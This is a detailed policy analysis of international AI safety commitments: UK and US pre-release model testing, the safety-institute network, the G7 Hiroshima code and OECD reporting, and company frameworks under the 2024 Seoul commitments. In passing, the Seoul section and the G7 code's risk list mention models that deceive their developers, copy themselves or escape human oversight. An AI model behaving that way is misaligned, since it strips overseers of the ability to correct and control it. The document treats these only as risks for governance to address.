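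Critics took the episode as proof that the British institute had been weak all along. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that a body relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for compulsory independent tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that one missed test was not necessarily a policy. I think a reader of the Bletchley text would side with Newton-Rex, because a government request was enough to interrupt access and nobody had broken a promise.

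On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American companies may again give the British institute early access to their models, but they are not required to. The White House could repeat its request with the next model.

### The international network of institutes

The institutes also tried to work together on testing. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the ten countries and the European Union that had taken part in the Bletchley testing session signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. A network of institutes was formed in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed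 in Seoul but were not founding members.

The network's joint exercises have mostly examined the tests themselves. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the scores. A second exercise covered ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the testers still needed people to check the verdicts of AI systems used as judges. In 2025 members moved on to testing AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

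This work is useful because two governments cannot rely on each other's results if their methods are inconsistent. But it falls short of the Bletchley promise. The first two exercises used models that anyone could already download, so the institutes did not have to negotiate access, but the tests could not affect the models' release.

In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, again without "safety". They met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on good testing practice. The new name describes the technical work fairly well and is presumably easier for the current American administration to accept.

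Neither China nor India was a founding member. China's absence matters more for testing because its developers publish some of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The British and American institutes jointly tested one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models at cyberattacks. But according to the AI Security Institute, two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released only four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The American framework applies only to closed models (TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026)). Its reviewers may persuade a company to hold back a dangerous ability, but a similar one may appear within months in a model they never saw.

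### What outsiders can check

Governments kept the part of the promise that depended only on them by building teams that can test frontier models. The British team publishes enough for outsiders to judge some of its work. Companies have also shared important models with governments before release, which was far from certain in April 2024.

It is much harder to tell how regularly they do so. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It did not say how many took place before release, or how many models the companies launched without a pre-release evaluation, so the 40 could cover nearly all of the important models or only a minority. The British institute names more of the models it has tested, but the public learned from the press that it had missed Mythos 5.1.

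The American framework is even harder to examine. The White House finished it by its August deadline but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies that met officials on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. Secrecy about the cyber benchmark is easy to defend, because publishing the test would help developers prepare for it and attackers learn from it. It is less obvious why the confidentiality rules or the choice of trusted partners must also be secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key ones (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

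There is some evidence that testing improves models. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements because of research and evaluations by CAISI and the British institute, and both companies described the changes publicly. The companies might have found the same faults themselves, though perhaps later. Nobody outside the companies and the two governments can say whether a test result has ever delayed a launch.

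## The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and its public reports

Two days before ministers met at Bletchley, the G7 published a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code is much more detailed than the Bletchley declaration about what governments want from developers. It led to a public website where companies describe how they manage AI risks. Most of the largest American developers have posted reports there, but nobody checks whether they are true.

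### How the G7 wrote the code

The G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 at their summit in Hiroshima, during Japan's presidency of the group and about six months after the release of ChatGPT. They left the details to their digital ministers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, drew up a survey of the risks and opportunities of generative AI. The ministers endorsed the survey in a statement on 7 September (G7, 2023) and moved on to a set of principles and a code of conduct. The leaders welcomed the principles and the code on 30 October.

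The guiding principles state 11 points briefly, and the code turns each into a list of practices. Companies can endorse the code but do not sign it. Inflection AI endorsed the code at once, and its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes it as building on promises that companies had made at the White House in July 2023. Much of the code was therefore probably familiar to the leading American developers.

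The G7 also presented the code as a stopgap for companies to follow while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches" (*Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*).

### The eleven actions

| Actions | What companies should do | Firm wording | Soft wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 6 | Test systems before and after release, fix faults, protect model weights | Developers "commit to devote attention" to a list of risks | They do so "as appropriate" |
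| 3, 4 and 5 | Publish reports on their systems, share information about incidents, disclose risk policies | Reports for "all new significant releases" | Sharing with public authorities "as appropriate" |
| 7, 10 and 11 | Mark AI-made content, support technical standards, protect personal data and intellectual property | Origin data "should include an identifier" of the service or model | Marking only "where technically feasible"; companies "are encouraged" to manage data quality |
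| 8 and 9 | Pay for safety research, build AI for problems such as climate change and disease | Developers "commit to invest" in tools that reduce risks | They "are encouraged to share research" |

The first action's long list of risks is quite forward-looking for 2023. It covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, bias and disinformation, as well as models that copy themselves or train other models, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

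The strongest verb in the code is "commit", a strange choice because the G7 governments used it on behalf of companies that had signed nothing. The governments also wrote "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" more than a dozen times in eight pages. The closest thing to a prohibition is the statement that companies "should not develop or deploy" advanced AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but the code sets no threshold for "substantial".

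The third action is much easier to check. A company that releases an important model should publish a report with details of its safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. An outsider could see which of a company's releases had such a report. The reporting system that the G7 eventually set up instead collects descriptions of how a whole organisation manages risk, and a company can complete it without accounting for each model.

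### How a company reports

The G7 governments also promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring whether companies follow it. Ministers meeting in Trento in March 2024 gave the task to the OECD, which tested a draft that summer with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The monitoring system opened on 7 February 2025, 15 months after the governments made the promise.

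Reporting is voluntary. *The HAIP [Hiroshima AI Process] Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is the best independent study of the reporting scheme's first version. An organisation could report if it developed or used advanced AI and was based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or another place that had accepted the OECD's recommendation on AI. The OECD defines an AI system so broadly that almost any organisation in these places qualified, including a preparatory school in South Korea.

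The organisation then answered 39 questions in seven sections:

- how it identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages them and keeps information secure
- what it publishes about its systems
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it tells users that content came from AI
- what safety research it pays for
- what it does for wider human interests, such as helping people to understand AI

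The reports had no page limit or fixed format. Companies could write about one model or the whole business, and some marked several questions "not applicable".

An organisation can submit its report at any time of year, once it has approved the report internally. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name and invites it to update them annually. It does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the answers before publishing them. Organisations that take part can get recognition under a HAIP "brand". The OECD warns that this is neither an endorsement of their practices nor a certification that they comply with the code, though a customer who sees the brand on a company's website could easily mistake it for either.

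The G7's "monitoring" consists of companies describing themselves. This has some value, because if a company publishes a false description, journalists, customers and its own staff have something specific to contradict.

### Who has reported

The first reports came out in April 2025, from 19 organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists them). By late November there were 24. Infosys, an Indian technology company, added the twenty-fifth on 29 December, and the total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The OECD then replaced the questionnaire. It published 31 reports under the new version on 2 October and had 35 by 19 November.

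Sixteen of the 25 original organisations are among those 35. The other nine had not reported again by then.

| Developer | First version (2025) | Version 2.0, by 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, 10 pages | Yes |
| Google | Yes, 28 pages | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, 30 pages | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes, 60 pages | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes, 23 pages | No, but pledged to report |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
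| Mistral AI | No | No, but pledged to report |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

No Chinese developer is on the list either, probably because of the rule on where an organisation must be based. The absence of Meta and xAI is harder to excuse, since both are American and companies of their size could complete the questionnaire with little effort.

Participation seems to depend a good deal on which government is recruiting. Japan, which started the process, supplied nine of the first 24 reports, more than any other country. France supplied none in 2025. In 2026 it held the G7 presidency, hosted the launch of the new version, and supplied ten of the 35 reports under it.

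In May 2026 the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report under version 2.0. By 19 November only about 20 of them had a published report. The pledge had no deadline, so the others are not strictly late. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September to include in its next analysis, and later changed the date to 15 January 2027. Anthropic reported too, although it was not among the organisations named.

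### What readers found in the reports

The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered the first 20 reports and was fairly favourable. In its press release, the OECD (2025) said leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and were evaluating risk in increasingly sophisticated ways. But the evidence came entirely from the developers, so a statement that many organisations use adversarial testing means that many report using it.

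Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, received 110 replies to a survey and interviewed people who had designed or used the reporting system. They considered the system a significant advance but found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Eight wrote as developers of AI and six as users of other companies' systems, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents.

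Anthropic and Microsoft both answered the same questionnaire in 2025. According to the annex by Bogen and colleagues, Anthropic's response was 10 pages long and Microsoft's was 60. Anthropic therefore wrote about a quarter of a page per question, and Microsoft about a page and a half. Readers can learn what each company chose to say about its testing, governance and incident handling, but they cannot tell from the lengths whether Microsoft takes more precautions or just describes them more fully. Anthropic also publishes much of its policy elsewhere, in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

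Even two answers of the same length can be hard to compare. Suppose that Larkfield and Osier, the hypothetical companies from earlier, both explain how they identify risks. Larkfield describes a rule that every major model goes through red-teaming, but doesn't say whether staff followed it. Osier describes in detail how it tested one model last spring, but doesn't say whether it tests every model that way. Even if both answers were completely honest, a reader couldn't tell from them which company is safer.

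Ranking or scoring the reports might help. University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 participating organisations proposed this, but the participants objected, according to Bogen and colleagues.

There is less evidence about whether reporting changes what companies do. Participants told the OECD that the exercise had internal benefits, which the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications summarises as capacity-building and coordination. Bogen and colleagues also thought it could push less experienced organisations to improve their risk management and larger ones to coordinate internally. This is plausible, since staff have to gather the answers from across the company. But these accounts come from volunteers, who had reasons to take part and to speak well of the exercise, and none includes an example of a company delaying or changing a model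 because of a report.

### Version 2.0 and the smaller firms

The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. The new questionnaire separates model developers, companies that build applications on other firms' models, and companies that only use AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for an explanation, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out. The questionnaire also has new questions about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with limited supervision.

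The first results on agents are more informative than most findings from the 2025 reports. OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, found that 26 of 31 organisations build or use agents. Of those 26, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. One of the eight, a firm with fewer than ten employees, considers what each tool "could do without human action". The low number is worrying because the damage an agent can do depends heavily on what it can reach, as in the Mythos 5 incident during British testing.

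*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, judged version 2.0 an improvement. It also found a basic gap in this kind of reporting, which allows a company to describe its risk management without naming any of the risks it faces. It proposes that companies report against a fixed catalogue of safeguards and state which risk each one addresses. One existing catalogue, from the American standards agency NIST, has 72 categories of practice.

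The value of the wider membership depends on what the system is for. The OECD wanted to reach beyond large model developers to the many firms that build on their models or use them. There is a decent case for this, since a hospital or bank is more likely to buy AI from one of these firms than directly from a frontier laboratory, and a careless user can do harm with a well-tested model. Smaller firms can also copy practices from the larger ones' reports.

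The case against is that the largest developers become harder to see. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI account for four of the 35 reports. A figure such as "77% of organisations with agents report practices to identify their risks" gives Anthropic the same weight as a one-person consultancy. The number of reports can also keep rising without Meta or xAI taking part. A form that a small firm can finish is also unlikely to include the questions that would most trouble a frontier laboratory, such as how a particular model performed on tests for biological weapons.

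On balance, the new form probably helps with scrutiny of the big developers, because its tick-boxes and separate roles make them easier to compare. The greater risk is that averages across different kinds of companies could mislead. The OECD could avoid much of this problem by publishing separate figures for the companies that train the most capable models, though it would still have to trust the companies' answers.

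### The Friends Group and the Évian summit

Japan has also gathered support from governments outside the G7. In May 2024 it founded the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for countries that "support the spirit" of the process, in the words of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. More than 49 countries and regions had joined at the start, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*, and the group had 66 members by March 2026. A Partners' Community of companies and other organisations grew from 16 members in February 2025 to 38 in March 2026. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the World Bank.

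Joining the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group requires almost nothing of a government. At their second meeting, in Tokyo in March 2026, the members announced an action plan for the following year, to be carried out "on a voluntary basis", according to the group. The group does give countries outside the G7 a way into the discussion, and the lack of such access was one of the complaints about Bletchley. But its size is a poor measure of what the code has achieved, because a member need not have changed any law or persuaded any company to report. CAIDP, itself a member of the Partners' Community, has urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law.

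G7 leaders have meanwhile paid less attention to the process. In 2024 they reaffirmed their commitment to the reporting system. At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, they focused on AI adoption and mentioned the Hiroshima process in an annex, as a way to build trust. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 summit missed an opportunity for progress on global AI governance* criticized the summit for mostly leaving out the governance of leading models.

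None of the nine texts that G7 leaders issued at Évian, France, on 15–17 June 2026 mentions the Hiroshima process. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026), which counts the institutions named in the texts, finds six mentions of the OECD and none of the process. The only paragraph on frontier AI is in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, and ask a group of cyber experts to share more information.

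The leaders did take an interest in AI at the summit, where the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other technology companies joined them (Euronews, 2026). Days after the United States banned foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the country access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The ban had made access to the models more urgent for the other governments than reading reports about them.

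The omission does not mean that the G7 has dropped the process. Less than three weeks earlier, its digital ministers had issued a declaration praising the revised reporting system as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" (G7, 2026). The OECD and Japan can run it without the leaders' help, but they will find it harder to persuade reluctant companies to report if the leaders show no interest. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and is better placed than any other member to recruit Meta and xAI if it wants to.

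### Scores for the governments

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, grades G7 governments on their summit promises. Each year its volunteers choose 20 commitments and search public documents and news reports for what each member did. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The group averages the scores of the eight members (counting the European Union) and converts the result to a percentage, so −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%.

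The AI scores look high:

- For a 2024 promise to make AI foster inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work, the average was 94%, with only France short of full marks (Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*).
- For a 2025 promise to sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI, it was 88%. Japan and the United States complied only partly (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*).
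- For a 2025 promise to use AI in energy systems and supply chains, it was also 88%, with partial scores for Japan and Britain.

The scale is generous, since a government that has only started work on every promise gets 50%. The promises are also undemanding. For example, a government can "sustain investments" by continuing what it already does, much as with Larkfield's pledge.

Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, counted 70 commitments on digital technology in 2025, about 47 of them on AI. The group graded two of those 47 for compliance. Across the 22 digital and AI commitments it has assessed over the years, average compliance is 74%, slightly below the 78% for G7 commitments in general. Britain has the highest compliance at 90% and Italy the lowest at 51%, while Japan has 71%, according to Scott.

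None of the 20 commitments that the group chose to grade in either 2024 or 2025 concerned the Hiroshima process. The leaders' 2024 promise to develop the reporting system would have been easy to grade, because the OECD opened the system within eight months.

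## The safety commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024

The companies' promises in Seoul are easier to check than the Hiroshima code because they came with a deadline. Britain and South Korea hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and announced on the first day that 16 developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later, and 12 of the 20 have published the safety framework they promised. The governments in Seoul also set themselves the task of working out when a model's risks become severe, but there is little sign that they finished.

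Nine of the first 16 signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai (China), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi). The four later signatories are Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. The UK government added new names to the list in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

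### Three outcomes and eight commitments

The companies promised to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, and to show how by publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit. The original signatories had almost nine months to do this, as the next summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The full text of the commitments is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

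The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and helping users to recognise AI-made images. Much of that list was already in the G7's code. The new part was eight commitments, grouped under three outcomes.

| Outcome | Commitment | What the company promises | Words that leave room for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manage risks effectively | I | Assess risks before release, and at other stages of a model's life | Before and during training only "as appropriate"; outside tests also "as appropriate" |
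| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable | "unless adequately mitigated"; home governments have a say "as appropriate" |
| | III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | No minimum level of protection |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme stop | It goes ahead if "they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough |
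| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | No amount |
| 2. Be accountable | VI | Keep to commitments I–V, and assign staff and money to them | "sufficient resources" |
| 3. Be open with outsiders | VII | Publish information about how it is carrying out the commitments | Not if this would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" |
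| | VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in judging its risks and its framework | "if at all" |

The last qualification is the most generous. A company can honour commitment VIII by explaining that it involves nobody.

The commitments cover only frontier models, which the signatories defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "the most advanced models". Unlike the threshold in the Bletchley definition, this one rises as models improve. A company that has fallen behind could therefore argue that most of the commitments no longer apply to its models, but the promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit has no exception for such companies.

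### When a company promised to stop

The central commitments are II and IV. Under them, a company decides in advance how much risk would be too much, and commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below that level.

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from earlier, sets its threshold at a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a known biological weapon. Larkfield tests a new model with its safeguards off and finds that it gives such help. Larkfield may still release the model if it adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and concludes that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If it cannot find safeguards that work, it has to both cancel the release and stop developing the model.

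Larkfield makes every judgement in this sequence and could set the threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. The main protection against this is a sentence at the end of the text saying it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This helps outsiders only if the company has written a threshold precise enough to test and publishes the results.

Companies' risk thresholds are hard to compare, even when they concern the same danger. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's policy in early 2025 used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline, according to an earlier edition. A new model looks more helpful when compared with older tools, so the same test results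 could put a model over OpenAI's threshold but under Anthropic's. The commitments allow each company to choose its own baseline. METR also notes that there is no agreement on what an "acceptable level" of risk would be.

Companies may also change their approach later, as long as they publicly explain why, and they have often done so. Anthropic has issued eight new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since the Seoul summit, most recently version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

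### How many companies published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the frameworks. METR introduced the idea in 2023, so it is not a neutral observer, but anyone can check whether a document exists. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the following status for the 20 signatories in December 2025.

| Position | Original 16 | Joined later |
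|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Another kind of document | IBM, Samsung | |
| Neither | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

On a strict count, 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) published what they had promised. Including IBM and Samsung raises the total to 14 (70%). Among the original 16 signatories, the rate is 63% on the strict count and 75% with IBM and Samsung included.

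The strict count is better because neither IBM nor Samsung published the plan it had promised for managing severe risks from frontier models. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. Samsung should be held to the promise because it chose to sign, although it may be unfair to expect such a plan from a company that makes phones.

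Even the strict count includes some late frameworks. xAI had only a draft in February 2025, and the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, dates xAI's full framework to 20 August.

Of the 12 frameworks on METR's list, no more than seven existed at the end of 2024, because at least five did not appear until February 2025. Two of the 12 belong to Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments. Some summaries misdate the list and wrongly say that 12 of the 16 had published a framework by December 2024.

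A company can publish a framework without including the promise to stop. METR looked for particular elements in each of the 12 and found thresholds for dangerous abilities in nine of them. Nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So 30% of the signatories had a framework with every part of the central promise in it, and METR counted an element as present even if the wording was loose. Cohere's framework, for instance, has neither thresholds nor conditions for halting anything. It deals mainly with risks to Cohere's business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. (What the frameworks require in detail is a larger subject, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*,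 assessed them against 65 criteria.)

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The figure ITU cited, that six of the 16 companies had fully met their commitments, comes from a tracker by the Midas Project, an American watchdog group. The tracker went online as the deadline passed. The Midas Project (2025) announced the results on 19 February, when some of the frameworks were less than two weeks old.

The tracker records whether each company had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise, and ten of the 16 had not. It also gives each company a letter grade for quality, based on the policy as written and, where there was evidence, on how the company had carried it out. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

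Ten of the original 16 signatories have a framework on METR's list, but only six passed the Midas Project's first test. The results differ mostly because METR recorded whether an element was present, while the Midas Project assessed whether the company had done everything it said it would. If the six signatories without a framework on the list all failed, then four companies with one must have failed too. Meta and xAI were two of these, even though METR found all three parts of the promise to stop in Meta's framework.

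The group also praised several policies, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for addressing the dangers that safety researchers had warned about, from biological weapons to models that deceive their developers. But it judged every company's thresholds vague and incomplete.

The letter grades are one small organisation's opinion, and a different reviewer could easily give a company a higher or lower grade. The result for the bottom six companies depends much less on opinion, if they are the same six that METR lists as having no framework.

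### The companies without a framework today

METR's list had the same 12 companies in March and December 2025, so none of the six missing companies had published a framework in the months after the deadline. The December list is the most recent evidence on Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI and MiniMax. Mistral and Zhipu still had not published frameworks by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

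Mistral is harder to excuse. It is Europe's best-known developer, and it reported in October 2026 that its new model, Mistral Large 4, was among the world's five strongest on an independent index of cyber abilities, so it can hardly argue that frontier risks don't apply to it.

The institute's index ranked Mistral last of nine companies for safety. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, and that customers can build in whatever safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It also argued that a few companies should not decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. Axios noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that its reviewers largely share that concern.

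This complaint about the grade may be fair, but it does not address the point about the framework. The Seoul text has no exception for open models, and Meta published its framework while it was giving away the weights of its Llama models. The case for deciding in advance is, if anything, stronger for an open model, because a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has shown no sign of changing course. He told CNBC in September that the American debate about AI safety had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence" (Constantin, 2026, *A cover for the negligence*).

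Mistral does test its models. It offered Large 4 as a preview on 6 October and held back the weights for the rest of the month. During that time, it gave cybersecurity specialists, selected partners and state authorities a version with fewer restrictions and stronger cyber abilities so they could look for dangers. It then released the weights as planned.

Zhipu did something similar in August. Its GLM-5.3 model scored 54% on a test of its ability to attack well-defended software, more than double its predecessor's 24%. The company had not aimed for so large a gain, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It published the scores and delayed releasing the weights by about two weeks so that security partners could examine the model.

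Both companies were therefore doing part of what they had promised in Seoul, and Zhipu was fairly open about its results. But neither had published a level of ability at which it would have withheld the weights, so outsiders know that the tests took place but can't tell whether any result would have stopped the release. Zhipu's surprise shows why companies agreed in Seoul to set thresholds in advance. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model, with customers waiting, is badly placed to decide how much danger to accept.

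### What the publication dates suggest

Some of the 12 frameworks would exist without the pledge. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month of the summit. These dates come from METR's list, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. The British government knew that some companies already had frameworks, since its announcement said that developers would publish them "unless they have already done so".

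Companies must have seen the Seoul text before they agreed to it, so Google DeepMind may have released its framework that month because of the upcoming summit. The pledge could not have caused the first versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks.

Several more companies published their frameworks close to the deadline. Meta published on 3 February 2025 and Microsoft on 8 February, while Amazon, Cohere and xAI issued documents dated the same month. Google DeepMind released a second version of its framework in February. The remaining four companies (G42, Magic, Naver and Nvidia) had published by March.

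At most ten of the 12 frameworks could be results of the pledge, or nine if Google DeepMind would have published anyway. The clustering in February 2025 is strong evidence that the deadline affected the timing. If each of the nine later frameworks had been equally likely to appear in any of the ten months from June 2024 to March 2025, the chance of five or more appearing in February would be less than one in a thousand. This calculation treats the companies as independent, which they are not, since they watch one another closely. But it's hard to think of another reason why Amazon, Meta and Microsoft should all have finished their frameworks in the same few days.

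These companies might eventually have published frameworks without the pledge, and the dates cannot rule that out. The European Union was drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI in the same months, and its drafters wanted similar documents. Business customers were also asking about safety. Perhaps Microsoft and Amazon would have written their frameworks anyway, and the pledge made them do so a year sooner. A year matters when models improve this quickly, but that would be a smaller effect than prompting nine new frameworks.

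Comparing signatories with other companies gives little evidence that the pledge led companies to publish safety frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign and had not published one by June 2026, but none of the three Chinese companies that signed has one on METR's list either. Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, as did three of the six from other countries. These groups are too small to prove much, but a company's nationality is a better predictor of whether it published than its signature is. American developers had critics, staff and legislators at home asking for these plans, while the pressure on Chinese developers comes mostly from their own regulators, who have different requirements.

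The pledge most likely influenced companies that were willing to write a safety framework but had no urgent reason to, such as Amazon and Microsoft, for which a public deadline seems to have been enough. Anthropic and OpenAI did not need the pledge to write theirs, and it was not enough to persuade Mistral or Zhipu. None of this is evidence that a framework made any company's models safer. The Future of Life Institute has since reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

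### The ministers' plan for shared thresholds

On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued the Seoul Declaration, in which they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". They backed cooperation between AI safety institutes, which led to the international network. The leaders only "note" the companies' commitments. No government undertook to check whether the companies kept them, and METR, the Midas Project and other private groups have done that work instead.

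Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed on a longer statement the next day. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published it in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China attended but did not sign, although it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and a Chinese company had just signed the commitments.

The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks from a model would be severe without proper safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. A government could keep to this by joining a few discussions, without agreeing to a threshold or even to a proposal for one.

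The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gave a much bolder account of the ministers' statement, saying countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' sentence about thresholds does not include the word "shared". Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would together set the level at which risks become severe.

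The two sets of thresholds were meant to fit together. Under commitment II, a company's thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements its home government has joined. If governments had agreed on what counts as severe, companies would have had a common reference point, and outsiders could have asked why one company had set its threshold higher. Existing treaties offer little guidance. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but doesn't specify how much help from a chatbot is too much.

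The ministers named two AI abilities that could pose severe risks. One is giving meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model's ability to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers did not mention cyberattacks.

No joint proposal on thresholds seems to have reached the Paris summit, which had a different agenda, and none has appeared since. The plan seems to have lapsed without the governments announcing that they had given it up.

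The governments had decent excuses for missing the first date, but those excuses are much weaker after two and a half years in which government testers have examined many of the leading models. The ministers had said they needed more data, and the companies held most of it. Nine months was very little time for 27 countries to agree on anything technical, let alone on how large a risk of mass death they would accept. A shared threshold would also have led people to ask what governments would do if a model crossed it, and most governments had no power to stop a release.

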